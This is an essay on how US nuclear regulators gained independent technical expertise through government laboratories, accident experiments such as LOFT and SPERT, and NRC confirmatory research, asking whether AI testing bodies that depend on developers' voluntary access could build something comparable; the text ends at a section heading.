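# Where nuclear regulators' independent expertise came from, and whether AI regulators could have the same

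## Background: reactors, regulators and government laboratories

A nuclear regulator decides whether a company may build and run a reactor. To decide well, its staff need to know things that the company might not tell them or might have got wrong. In the United States, much of that knowledge came from inside the government. The wartime bomb project built the first reactors, the federal government held a legal monopoly on the technology until 1954, and government laboratories kept studying reactor accidents after private firms began selling reactors to electricity companies.

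Private companies built the most capable AI models, and officials who want to test one before its release have to ask for it. The contrast with nuclear regulation may be less sharp than many writers on AI policy suggest. They see a fundamental difference between nuclear regulators, who had public experts to call on, and AI regulators, who must ask companies for access, data and explanations. But nuclear regulators also worked from documents that companies wrote, and private firms ran a good part of the government's own nuclear facilities. Judging how much the two cases differ requires some knowledge of what reactors do, who built them, and what a regulator needs to find out.

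### Why a reactor needs cooling after it stops

Every large commercial reactor now running in the United States uses ordinary water as its coolant. The core holds tens of thousands of thin metal tubes filled with pellets of uranium oxide. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones and releases heat and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Water flowing past the tubes carries away the heat and slows the neutrons to the speeds at which they split uranium most readily. In a boiling-water reactor, the water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel and drives a turbine directly. In a pressurised-water reactor, the more common type, very high pressure keeps the water liquid at about 300 degrees Celsius. This water heats a second loop of water, which boils.

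Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pushing in control rods, which absorb neutrons. But they cannot stop the radioactive fragments of split uranium from decaying, and this decay continues to heat the fuel. At the moment of shutdown, decay heat is 6 to 7 per cent of full power. A plant that delivers 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat when running, so it still makes roughly 200 just after shutdown, about 40 after an hour and about 15 after a day. Water has to keep moving over the core throughout this time to carry the heat away.

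A loss-of-coolant accident is a pipe break that drains this water. In the case designers worry about most, one of the largest pipes in a pressurised-water reactor snaps, the pressure collapses, and within about half a minute most of the water flashes to steam and blows out through the break. The chain reaction stops because too little water is left to slow the neutrons, but decay heat continues to heat the uncovered fuel. At around 1,200 degrees, the metal tubes begin to react fast with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat. If nothing stops the heating, the fuel melts.

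The emergency core cooling system is supposed to intervene. Tanks of water under gas pressure empty into the vessel by themselves once the pressure there has fallen, and pumps then take over. It is hard to predict whether the water will reach the fuel in time, because steam rising off the hot core pushes back against it, and some of it may run round the inside of the vessel and straight out through the break. Engineers cannot test this on a working power plant, so they rely on safety codes, which are computer programs that predict how a reactor behaves in an accident, and check the codes against smaller experiments. In the early 1970s the quality of that evidence became the subject of a long public fight.

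The possible damage from a reactor accident was large enough to change how officials regulated. Murphy, a Columbia law professor who sat on licensing panels himself, wrote in *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards* in the late 1960s that the size of the conceivable accident was the most singular aspect of reactor safety. He cited a 1957 study by staff of Brookhaven National Laboratory and others, who put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of damage. They thought the chance of it exceedingly small and cautioned, as Murphy repeats, that the figures meant little except as a range. Murphy also observed that governments ordinarily let people use a dangerous substance until accidents reveal the danger, but with reactors the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to build one. Because hardly any accidents had happened, the evidence had to come from calculation and experiment,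 which required people competent to do both.

### From government monopoly to licensed industry

The Manhattan Project, the army's secret programme to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942, and that December its scientists in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction. Congress put the technology under civilian control with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five commissioners. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) recounts that the law made the AEC the owner of all fissionable material and of the plants that produced bomb components. (Walker was the official historian of the AEC's successor, though he states that the agency put no restrictions on him.) Private firms could neither own nor possess a reactor. Civilian uses were a secondary aim, and the government kept most of what it knew secret.

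The pressurised-water reactor, which came to dominate the civilian market, was first developed for submarines. In the late 1940s a joint navy and AEC group under Captain Hyman Rickover hired Westinghouse to develop a compact version. A land-based prototype ran in Idaho in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* put to sea on nuclear power in January 1955. The same group then led construction of Shippingport, in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale American nuclear plant devoted to making electricity, which started up in December 1957. The AEC owned the reactor, and a local utility, Duquesne Light, supplied the turbine side and ran the plant. Westinghouse went on to sell pressurised-water reactors commercially and became one of the two leading vendors (companies that design and sell reactors). The other was General Electric, whose boiling-water design drew on government work at Argonne National Laboratory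 near Chicago.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the US government's monopoly on reactors. Private companies could now own them with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), though the government kept title to the nuclear fuel. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) attribute this change more to the cold war than to any energy shortage, saying officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would take the lead in civilian reactors and gain the prestige.

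In 1953, in the run-up to that law, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the powerful congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, held hearings on peaceful uses of the atom. Spokesmen for private firms told the committee that industry could make progress only if the government relaxed its restrictions on technical data. The companies were asking the state to tell them how the technology worked, in contrast to the situation in AI. They continued to seek government help after the law passed. In January 1955 the AEC announced a demonstration programme, offering to research power reactors in its own laboratories, subsidise research by the companies, and waive its charges for the use of fuel for seven years. By that August, five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for plants, and only two of them planned to proceed without federal help.

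The AEC now had three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. For the third, it set up a regulatory staff and a two-step licensing procedure. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which required "reasonable assurance" of safety but not a finished design, and later for a licence to operate. Each application was reviewed by the staff and by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts that the AEC had formed on its own initiative.

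Congress wrote that committee into law after a dispute over one reactor. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie. The advisory committee had reservations, but the AEC granted the construction permit anyway, which infuriated the Joint Committee. In 1957 Congress made the advisory committee a statutory body with at most fifteen members and required it to review every application for a power reactor. Its reports had to go on the public record, so the commissioners could still overrule their experts but could no longer do so quietly.

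Critics continued to object that one agency should not both promote and regulate a technology. A reorganisation in 1961 separated the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) from its promotional side. Gross (1976), in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, reports that many critics conceded the separation was real at staff level but pointed out that the same five commissioners still oversaw both. Citizens' groups, believing that the industry had captured the agency, began to join licensing hearings as formal parties. Congress ended the arrangement with the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975 the AEC's licensing work passed to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which the law also gave a research office. Weapons, reactor development and the laboratories went to a separate energy agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC's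 timeline of its own history gives the conflict of interest as the reason for the split.

The 1974 split therefore separated the regulator from nearly all the large experimental facilities. If the NRC wanted a test that needed a reactor or a large experimental rig, it would usually have to buy the work from laboratories that belonged to the department in charge of promoting nuclear energy.

### Who owns, runs and pays for the national laboratories

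The American nuclear programme's government laboratories were staffed mostly by contractors' employees rather than civil servants. The Manhattan Project had worked through contractors, and the AEC continued to do so. In 1952, by Walker's figures, the agency employed about 6,700 people directly, while its contractors employed about 135,000, or twenty times as many. In 1969 the numbers were about 7,200 and 125,000.

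The contractors ranged from universities to industrial companies. The University of California ran the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. Groups of universities ran Argonne and Brookhaven, the latter devoted entirely to peaceful research. Union Carbide, a chemicals company, ran Oak Ridge in Tennessee. General Electric operated the Hanford Works in Washington state, which made plutonium for bombs, while also developing reactors to sell. Westinghouse ran the laboratory near Pittsburgh where the naval reactor was developed. Some of the companies that later came before the regulator as vendors had learned the trade on these government contracts. The claim that the state "had the expertise" therefore needs qualifying. The state owned the sites, chose the work and paid for it, but from the start many of the people who knew how to do it worked for companies.

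The pattern has lasted. The Department of Energy today owns seventeen national laboratories, and sixteen are run by contractors, which are universities, companies and non-profit institutes, often in partnership. Federal employees staff the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Most of the sixteen are legally federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), privately run bodies that work mainly for a government sponsor under a long contract. Congress pays for most of the research through the department's budget, but other agencies can also buy work from the laboratories, as the NRC does. A history of the NRC's fire research by Woods, Salley and Nowlen (2009) is a small example, since two of its authors worked in the NRC's research office and the third at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

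A laboratory of this kind is attractive to a regulator because its scientists don't depend on an NRC licence or a vendor's orders to stay in business. They may not be as independent of the Department of Energy.

### Data, access and judgement

A regulator that "depends on industry" may depend on it for data, access, judgement or some combination of these. It helps to distinguish them because a government obtains each in a different way.

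Data are the recorded facts about a particular product, such as drawings, material tests, operating records and the results of accident calculations. Under the AEC, these came overwhelmingly from the applicant, the company asking for permission. According to a description of the process that Murphy quotes, the staff would usually find that an application lacked information on one or more points, or would disagree with its safety evaluation. They met with the company and sent it written questions, and the company answered by amending its application. The staff could keep doing this because the company wanted their approval. Murphy notes that no applicant had yet pressed on with a project over the staff's objection. A government that can refuse permission can get data this way in any industry, whoever invented the technology.

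A regulator can get data from an applicant only if the data exist. In the mid-1950s, according to Walker and Wellock, experience offered little guidance on how radiation changes the materials of a reactor, how long steel lasts under stress inside one, or how water reacts with uranium and other elements there. Answering these questions required experiments, so a regulator could not have settled them by writing to the applicant.

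Access means being able to inspect, measure or break the object itself. This is easy with cars. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a comparison with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside. The agency can buy the cars from a dealer, so it doesn't need the manufacturer's cooperation. Access is harder with reactors. An inspector can walk through a plant and read its instruments, but cannot break a main pipe to see what happens. A government can build a smaller reactor and run damaging tests on that, but the smaller reactor is only similar to the vendor's product. How much it reveals about the large one is a separate technical question, and often the hardest one. An AI model is a very large file of numbers on the developer's computers. A tester may need a version without the public version's filters, and normally only the developer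 can provide it. The US government's testing centre, under its earlier name CAISI, said in a May 2026 release that developers frequently do.

Judgement is the ability to tell whether a firm's claims are right and whether it has left out something important. A regulator exercises it most visibly in confirmatory analysis, when its own staff repeat the applicant's calculation or test to see if they get the same answer. Much of it is less visible, such as knowing which assumption in a 400-page report to question. In 1956 the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, C. Rogers McCullough, told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low "is a matter of competent judgment". The AEC went to his committee for that judgement, and its staff also called on consultants and other government agencies, such as the Geological Survey for rock and groundwater and the Weather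 Bureau for meteorology.

Judgement is the hardest of the three for a regulator to get, because no statute can compel a firm to hand it over. People acquire it by working with the technology for years, and if they can do that only at a vendor, the regulator has to hire from vendors or go without. A regulator with plenty of the other two can still be helpless. For example, an official with access to every room in the plant and a full set of drawings can't do much with them if he has no idea how steam and water behave in a broken pipe.

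A public laboratory with its own test reactor can supply some of all three, since it produces data that no firm controls, gives the government a machine to experiment on, and trains people who have seen fuel fail. That is the strongest reason for thinking that state origin mattered. But a regulator could also have had one without the others. The NRC, for example, might have had first-rate judgement available to it and still have relied on vendors for nearly every number about a particular plant. "Independent" therefore has to mean only that the staff could reach a conclusion the company disliked, on grounds the company had not supplied.

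### The AI bodies, and two questions

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The US Commerce Department tests their models through a centre that opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*), and since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It works through agreements with developers that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as voluntary. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, also dates from November 2023 and belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It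 was called the AI Safety Institute until Kyle, the minister, replaced "Safety" with "Security" (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

Neither body issues licences, so neither can respond to an incomplete application as the AEC's staff did. A legislature could give them that power by statute, but it could not create by statute the people and test facilities that the American government already had when it licensed its first private reactor. The remaining questions are what made nuclear expertise independent, to the extent that it was, and whether governments can get the same for AI when they are starting without a comparable base of people and facilities.

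## The case that government origin kept nuclear expertise public

The case for state origin has several parts, and it is possible to accept some of them while doubting others:

1. The US government invented the technology. Its scientists and contractors built the first reactors before any company had a commercial reason to.
2. The government owned the nuclear fuel and the sites, so until the mid-1950s nobody in the country could do serious reactor work anywhere else.
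3. The first generation of specialists therefore learned their trade on government projects, at government expense.
4. When companies began selling reactors, the government gave them designs and data but kept its own laboratories and test sites.
5. A regulator that can call on those laboratories can test a vendor's claim against evidence that the vendor did not produce.

If all five hold, the regulator had experts and facilities independent of the companies it regulated because the state developed nuclear technology before those companies did.

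The early history is largely undisputed. The government's Idaho laboratory, once called INEEL, dates the first usable electricity from nuclear fission to 1951, at its own Experimental Breeder Reactor No. 1. The claim about training needs more care, because so many of the specialists worked for contractors. But the argument depends most on what happened after companies started selling reactors. A government could keep its laboratories open for decades without their producing anything that helped a regulator, so it matters what the laboratories did and whether their results bore on vendors' claims.

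Much of the evidence comes from the National Reactor Testing Station, which the AEC opened in the Idaho desert in 1949. The site was remote enough for engineers to damage reactors on purpose.

### Breaking reactors on purpose

Lobner writes in *Remembering the Importance of the Boiling Reactor Experiments (BORAX) Conducted in Idaho* that before 1952, engineers thought water boiling inside a core would make a reactor destructively unstable. Samuel Untermyer, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, suspected the opposite. Steam is much less dense than water and slows fewer neutrons, so a core that begins to boil ought to lose power. Argonne built a small reactor called BORAX-I to test this. When the staff quickly pulled out control rods, the power shot up, the water boiled, and the steam shut the reaction down.

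In July 1954, when the government scientists had finished with the reactor, they deliberately destroyed it by ejecting a control rod at high speed. The result was worse than they had calculated. Most of the fuel melted, and a steam explosion burst the tank and scattered the wreckage. They had learned that boiling would protect a reactor against ordinary power surges, but that a large enough surge would happen too fast for boiling to stop it. Lobner credits the BORAX series with laying the engineering foundation for commercial boiling-water reactors, which General Electric later sold. Government scientists therefore knew something about how these reactors failed before anyone had bought one.

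The Special Power Excursion Reactor Tests (SPERT) made such experiments routine. Phillips Petroleum, the oil company that ran much of the Idaho site for the AEC, operated four SPERT reactors from 1955 onwards. Its engineers set off power bursts of known size and recorded how high the power went, how quickly it fell and what happened to the fuel. In November 1962 they destroyed a core made of thin aluminium-clad plates, the kind of fuel that research reactors use. In 1963 and 1964 they tried violent bursts on uranium oxide pellets, the fuel in commercial plants. These bursts split a few of the metal tubes that held the pellets but left the core mostly intact. Part of the reason is that uranium-238, which makes up most of commercial fuel, captures more neutrons as it gets hotter. This slows the reaction within thousandths of a second, even if no water boils.

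Regulators used these measurements. A 1974 AEC guide, based largely on SPERT and similar tests, set a limit of 280 calories of heat per gram of fuel for accidents in which a control rod shoots out of the core. The public experts could also get things wrong. In 1980, Idaho researchers reexamined the data and argued that the limit was too high.

SPERT provided little information about what would happen if a pipe broke. To study that, Idaho engineers built Semiscale, a model of a reactor's cooling system with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. It was cheap to run, and they could repeat a test without making anything radioactive. In late 1970 they heated the model core, opened a break and injected emergency water. Most of the water left through the break without reaching the core, because steam held it back. The result set off a public fight over whether emergency cooling worked at all.

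Semiscale was too small and simple to settle the matter. Its first core was only about nine inches tall, and it had one cooling loop, while a power plant has two to four. Its electric heaters also released stored heat differently from fuel pellets. An NRC report later compared Semiscale's heaters with the nuclear fuel in a much larger Idaho facility, the Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), to establish how far heaters could substitute for fuel in tests where coolant escapes.

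### How a small reactor can stand in for a large one

LOFT was a working pressurised-water reactor that produced 50 megawatts of heat at full power, compared with about 3,000 for a large commercial reactor. It isn't obvious that results from draining the small reactor apply to the large one, and the reasoning starts from the decay heat each must remove.

For the 3,000-megawatt core, that is about 195 megawatts at shutdown and roughly 40 an hour later. Boiling a kilogram of water at atmospheric pressure takes about 2.26 megajoules, so 40 megawatts boils away nearly 18 kilograms a second, or more than 60 tonnes an hour. If boiling alone removes the heat, the emergency system has to replace at least that much water, and nearly five times as much immediately after shutdown.

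A 50-megawatt core, with one-sixtieth the power of the large plant's, makes about 3.3 megawatts of heat at shutdown and about 0.7 after an hour. If its cooling system also holds one-sixtieth as much water, each cubic metre must carry away as much heat as in the large plant.

The break has to shrink as well. Suppose that water escapes at a rate of G kilograms per second through each square metre of the opening, that the opening has an area A, and that the system holds a mass of water M. The fraction of its water that the reactor loses each second is

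G × A / M

G depends on the pressure and temperature of the water at the break, and the small reactor can match both. Dividing A and M by sixty therefore leaves the fraction unchanged. The small reactor empties in the same time as the large one, and its fuel heats up on the same schedule. An event that comes five seconds after the break in one reactor should come about five seconds after the break in the other.

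Engineers call this power-to-volume scaling, and LOFT followed it only roughly. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) gives the volume of its cooling system as 7.63 cubic metres, about 1/45 of the 346.6 at Trojan, a commercial plant in Oregon. But in the test closest to normal commercial operation, LOFT ran at 36.7 megawatts, about 1/96 of the 3,540 at Zion, a similar plant near Chicago. LOFT therefore had only about half as much power per cubic metre of water as the commercial plants. Its operators instead matched the heat from the hottest part of the fuel, which was 39.4 kilowatts per metre of tube at both LOFT and Zion. This was sensible because the hottest tubes fail first.

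Other features don't shrink in proportion. If a vessel keeps its shape while its volume falls by a factor of sixty, its lengths shrink by a factor of about 3.9, the cube root of sixty, and the wall area per litre of water rises by the same factor. The hot metal walls boil some of the incoming water, so they have a greater effect in a small reactor. LOFT's core was also less than half as long as Zion's, so the water had a shorter distance to rise. Linebarger states in *Summary of LOCE L2-2/L2-3 Analysis and LOFT/Zion Prototypic Study* that the LOFT experiments were not demonstrations of what a full-scale plant would do. To predict that, a regulator still needed a safety code, which LOFT could help to check.

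### What LOFT found

The project took a long time to produce evidence. Modro and colleagues trace LOFT in its final form to May 1967, when its mission changed to include the emergency systems that vendors were adding to their plants. The first large-break test with a nuclear core came in December 1978. By then about seventy commercial reactors were running in the United States, all licensed by the AEC and NRC without results from that test. But Modro and colleagues say that even then engineers had few other experiments to rely on, and that the available computer codes were too simple for the behaviour they expected. EG&G Idaho, a contractor, ran the reactor. The NRC sponsored the early tests, and a consortium of ten countries funded the later ones, the last of which took place in July 1985.

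In each large-break test, operators opened fast valves to imitate one of the main inlet pipes snapping in two. In the first test, L2-2, the fuel tubes initially heated up about as fast as the codes had predicted. Then, about five and a half seconds after the break, the whole core unexpectedly cooled, several seconds before any emergency water had gone in.

The main pumps were still pushing water into the vessel through the undamaged loop. Hot water from the core had reached the break, where it flashed to steam and choked the outflow. For about two seconds, more water entered than left, and the surplus flowed up through the core. The codes had overestimated how fast water would leave through the break, so they predicted that water at the top of the core would stand still when it was actually moving upwards.

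The NRC made the next test, L2-3, a "standard problem", an exercise in which different organisations calculate the result of the same experiment and compare their answers with the measurements. *Quick-Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L2-3* (Reeder, 1979) gives the results. Of the two government codes, RELAP4, from the Idaho laboratory, overestimated the temperature of the hottest fuel by about 100 degrees, and TRAC, from Los Alamos, by about 50. Combustion Engineering, a reactor vendor, overestimated it by about 95. The NRC could judge how accurate each calculation was only because it had a measurement that no vendor controlled.

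Converted to Celsius, the main comparisons from Reeder and from Modro and colleagues are these:

| Test | Hottest fuel tube, measured | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| L2-2, 1978 | 516 °C | Higher, with no early cooling |
| L2-3, 1979 | 641 °C | About 740 °C (RELAP4), about 690 °C (TRAC) |
| L2-5, 1982 | 804 °C | 809 °C (RELAP5) |
| LP-LB-1, 1984 | 988 °C | About 930 °C (TRAC, corrected and rerun after the test) |

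The fuel stayed well below the legal limit of 1,204 °C in all four tests, and Modro and colleagues conclude that a large pipe break is much less severe than engineers had feared. They also judge that the loss of emergency water through the break, the problem that had made Semiscale notorious, was no longer a concern. Linebarger's figures for L2-2 and L2-3 put the loss at about a third of the water, which is much less than in Semiscale but still significant.

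The codes' record is more mixed than the table suggests. In the first two tests they erred on the safe side because they missed the early cooling altogether. Reeder reports that only one calculation of L2-3 predicted it, using a version of TRAC with a different formula for the temperature at which water can wet hot metal again. In L2-5 the operators disconnected the pumps from their flywheels to make the flow die away quickly and prevent the early cooling. RELAP5 came within 5 degrees of the measured peak, but put the peak much too early and missed a spell of cooling that spread down from the top of the core. A first NRC report on the test said that the calculated peak agreed very well with the measurement, and listed the missed cooling among the discrepancies. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) similarly judged that several countries' calculations of L2-5 got the heating about right but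 were less good at predicting when the fuel would cool. In LP-LB-1, the hottest of the four tests, the corrected code erred in the dangerous direction, with a result about 60 degrees too low.

The researchers also had to show that the early cooling was real. They had fixed thermometers to the outside of the fuel tubes, where they could act as cooling fins. Scientists at Idaho ran separate experiments, some with fuel in another government reactor, and concluded that the cooling did happen but that the thermometers made the fuel look somewhat cooler than it was. In 1989 Modro and colleagues still had no agreed correction for this error. Few organisations could have pursued a doubt like this, because settling it took a second reactor.

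It is harder to say whether a commercial plant would cool itself in the same way. Linebarger's calculations for Zion suggest that it would do so more strongly, with about three times as much surplus water entering the vessel for its size. But he used RELAP4, which had just failed to predict the early cooling in LOFT. He says the code had predicted the flow of water in LOFT quite accurately, and R. A. Nelson, in a companion paper, concludes that further work should concentrate on how the codes calculate heat transfer. Modro and colleagues, however, blame the flow through the break for at least part of the error in L2-2. The result for Zion is therefore plausible, but it has never been tested in a full-sized plant.

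One LOFT finding showed a weakness in a safety method the industry wanted to use. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators needed a way to tell whether the core was still under water. Reactor companies recommended thermometers just above the core, which they expected to register hot steam if the fuel overheated. In the recovery phase of the L2-5 test, the LOFT operators tried to control the water level using temperatures measured above the core. According to Modro and colleagues, cooling had become inadequate before 200 seconds, but the readings didn't show it until about 370 seconds. An NRC report then examined four LOFT tests to determine the limits of the industry's method. A public facility had produced evidence on an open safety question that the companies had not supplied and might not have welcomed.

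### A public calculation of risk

LOFT could show what happens after a pipe breaks, but not how often pipes break or emergency pumps fail to start. In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study to estimate those frequencies and put Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge of it. The newly created NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*.

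Rasmussen's team began with a list of things that could go wrong and drew a branching diagram for each. The diagram for a broken pipe, for example, branched on whether the electric power stayed on and then on whether the pumps started. For every branch, the team worked backwards through the valves, switches and human actions that could cause a failure, and estimated how often each one fails. Multiplying along a branch gives the frequency of that accident. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed, both should happen together about once in a million years. This calculation holds only if nothing causes both failures, as a fire or an earthquake could.

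The study examined two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. It found that the large pipe break, the accident regulators had worried about most, contributed less to the risk than small leaks, equipment faults and operator errors.

Because the NRC had published the study's method and numbers, other people could and did criticise them. A review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. This was a small leak made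 worse by human error, the sort of accident the study had ranked above the large break. One misleading instrument showed the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. In a LOFT test with a leak at the top of that tank, the tank filled up once water elsewhere in the system had begun to boil.

The *Reactor Safety Study* is good evidence that the government could make its own estimate of the risk instead of accepting the vendors' claims. The team judged the risk independently, but it worked largely from the industry's data and needed drawings and procedures from the owners of the two plants it studied.

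### Section 205 and the word "confirmatory"

When Congress split up the AEC in 1974, it had to decide how a regulator without laboratories would keep getting this kind of help. In section 205 of the Energy Reorganization Act (*42 USC 5845*), it created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC. The office's main functions are to recommend the research the NRC needs for licensing and related work, and to do that research or contract for it.

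The section also requires the heads of other federal agencies to supply the research that the NRC requests, which the NRC must pay for. They must also give the NRC information and "physical access" to their facilities to help it acquire the expertise that licensing requires. Congress evidently expected NRC staff to gain expertise by spending time at places like Idaho. A 2016 NRC report quotes the congressional negotiators' explanation that the agency should have "an independent capability for developing and analyzing technical information".

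This arrangement put the fourth and fifth steps of the state-origin argument into law. The laboratories stayed with the government, and the regulator got a right to buy their services. The NRC used that right. According to its *Nuclear Research Programs To Ensure Public Health and Safety* (2001), the Energy Department's national laboratories performed most of the work sponsored by its research office. The office also had its own experts. In 2016 it had about 220 staff, nearly a third of them with doctorates, and spent around $50 million a year on outside work.

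Much of this research is usually called "confirmatory", a word that doesn't appear in section 205. In *A Strong and Viable Technical Service Organization to Meet Current and Future*, three members of the office, West, Thomas and Iyengar, define it as experiments, or the development of analytical tools, that let NRC staff independently check an applicant's or licensee's analysis. One of the NRC's regulatory offices requests the research, which is usually fairly short. Its purpose, they write, is to "confirm or refute" what the industry puts forward, even though the word "confirmatory" can sound as if the office exists to agree with the industry.

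The word does imply a limit on the office's research. West and colleagues say that the industry is responsible for proving a plant safe, and that its research provides much of the information the NRC needs. The office does research where the industry's doesn't go far enough. It also does some longer-term work on problems the industry may not be pursuing, but it starts projects only with the agreement of the commissioners or the regulatory offices.

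They give one example in which the NRC acted first. After a pipe break, water collects at the bottom of the reactor building, and pumps send it back through the core. Debris can clog the strainers in front of the pumps, and the NRC's researchers suspected that chemical reactions in the water might make this worse. Their small initial studies suggested a real problem. They then investigated it jointly with the industry before running a larger programme of their own, which raised further questions that the companies had to research themselves. The regulator knew enough to raise a problem that was missing from the applicants' documents. But it also worked with the companies, so "independent" here can't mean separate from the industry.

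### Checking a vendor's claim: the AP600

The NRC's review of the AP600 shows how these pieces fit together. Westinghouse applied on 26 June 1992 for certification of the design, a pressurised-water reactor producing about 600 megawatts of electricity. Certification approves a standard design so that a utility can order it later without reopening every question. After an accident, the AP600 cools its core without pumps. Gravity drains water from tanks, compressed gas pushes in more, and heated water rises, which keeps the water circulating. This removes a lot of equipment that can break. But gravity drives water much more weakly than a pump does, so a modest error in the steam pressure in a pipe could change whether a calculation shows water reaching the core.

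The review began with Westinghouse's own safety analysis. For each accident on a standard list, the company had to state the starting conditions, assume that an important piece of safety equipment also failed, and calculate what would happen. It used its own computer codes, but the one for large pipe breaks descended from a code that a government laboratory in Washington state had written for the NRC. So the knowledge that passed from government to firms included some of the tools for checking safety. This supports the state-origin argument, but it also means that an error in a shared ancestor code could appear in both Westinghouse's results and the NRC's.

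NRC staff then had to compare the results with the legal limits in a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.46, which the AEC adopted after the public hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s. After a loss of coolant:

- the hottest fuel tube must stay at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C);
- steam must not oxidise more than 17 per cent of the thickness of a tube at any point;
- the hydrogen from that reaction must not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the metal around the fuel reacted;
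- the core must keep a shape that water can still cool;
- and the system must be able to go on removing decay heat for as long as necessary.

An applicant can get its numbers by following the deliberately pessimistic assumptions in the regulation's Appendix K. It must, for example, take decay heat to be 20 per cent higher than a standard curve gives. Linebarger notes that it also may not count on the early cooling seen in LOFT, even if its calculation predicts the right flow of water. Since 1988 it has been able to make a realistic calculation instead and add an allowance for uncertainty. The NRC could offer this option because years of public experiments had shown how wide the uncertainty was, so research that lets a regulator challenge vendors can also let it relax a rule for them.

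The staff next did their own calculation, a basic form of confirmatory analysis. They modeled the AP600 in RELAP5, the successor to the code that had performed poorly on LOFT, and simulated the same kinds of accident. Westinghouse supplied the dimensions of the pipes and tanks, which nobody else had, while the NRC and its contractors supplied the equations and decided how to represent the plant.

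RELAP5 had a good record by then, but mostly on reactors with pumps. Before relying on it or on Westinghouse's codes, the staff needed experiments with a gravity-fed system. Most of these came from three test rigs that contained no nuclear fuel.

- **SPES-2**, in Piacenza in northern Italy, was as tall as the real plant and ran at full pressure, with about 1/400 of the volume. It belonged to SIET, an Italian test company, and Westinghouse and Italian partners paid for the programme. NRC staff had told Westinghouse that it needed a full-height test at full pressure.
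- **APEX**, at Oregon State University, was a quarter of the height and ran at lower pressure. The university built it with money from Westinghouse and the Department of Energy, and the NRC later paid for tests of its own there.
- **ROSA**, at Tokai in Japan, was again full height, with about 1/30 of the volume. The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute had built it in the 1980s for Japanese research. The NRC paid to have it altered to resemble the AP600 and chose the tests.

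The staff compared the codes with the measurements from these rigs and sent Westinghouse questions wherever a calculation disagreed with a test or a document was incomplete. The company answered several thousand such questions during the review, sometimes with new analysis and sometimes by changing its application. An NRC meeting agenda shows that the staff also reviewed the contracts, quality programmes and audits through which Westinghouse supervised its foreign testers. The NRC published its *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP600 Standard Design* in September 1998, more than six years after the application.

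This is close to what we would expect if the state-origin argument were right. The regulator had its own code, which originated in a government laboratory, and people who knew how to use it. It could require an experiment at the applicant's expense and commission others that the applicant did not control. The codes remain in public hands. The NRC has since combined RELAP and TRAC into a code called TRACE. *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, the NRC's 2026 description of the office, lists a branch that maintains such codes and uses them for independent analyses of new designs.

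However, this expertise was public only in a narrow sense. Westinghouse sent the NRC its full results from the Italian rig, so the government could check the company's data. But an entry in the NRC's document index shows that the agency withheld the proprietary version from everyone else, so outside scientists could see only an edited copy.

LOFT had shut down years earlier, and its reactor, which relied on powerful pumps, would have been a poor model of the AP600 in any case. The NRC ran its largest experiments on a rig that another country's government had built. When Westinghouse followed the AP600 with a larger version, the AP1000, the NRC sponsored eight tests at Oregon State of accidents beyond those the design is required to handle, in a facility that Westinghouse had initially funded. The NRC had inherited mainly its codes and the people who understood them from the weapons and submarine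 era. It could rent test rigs as long as it had a budget and staff who knew which experiments to ask for.

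## The case that nuclear regulators depended on industry after all

Although the AEC owned many laboratories, its regulatory staff relied mainly on calculations from vendors' own computer codes when deciding whether a commercial reactor would survive a broken pipe. To a sceptic of the state-origin argument, this reliance matters more than the number of government laboratories. A public laboratory helps a regulator only if it studies the right question, gets an answer before the licensing decision, and can tell the regulator what it found. In the dispute over emergency cooling between 1970 and 1973, the laboratories were studying the right question, but they had started late, and the AEC made it hard for them to talk to its regulatory staff.

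### Research that the vendors didn't want

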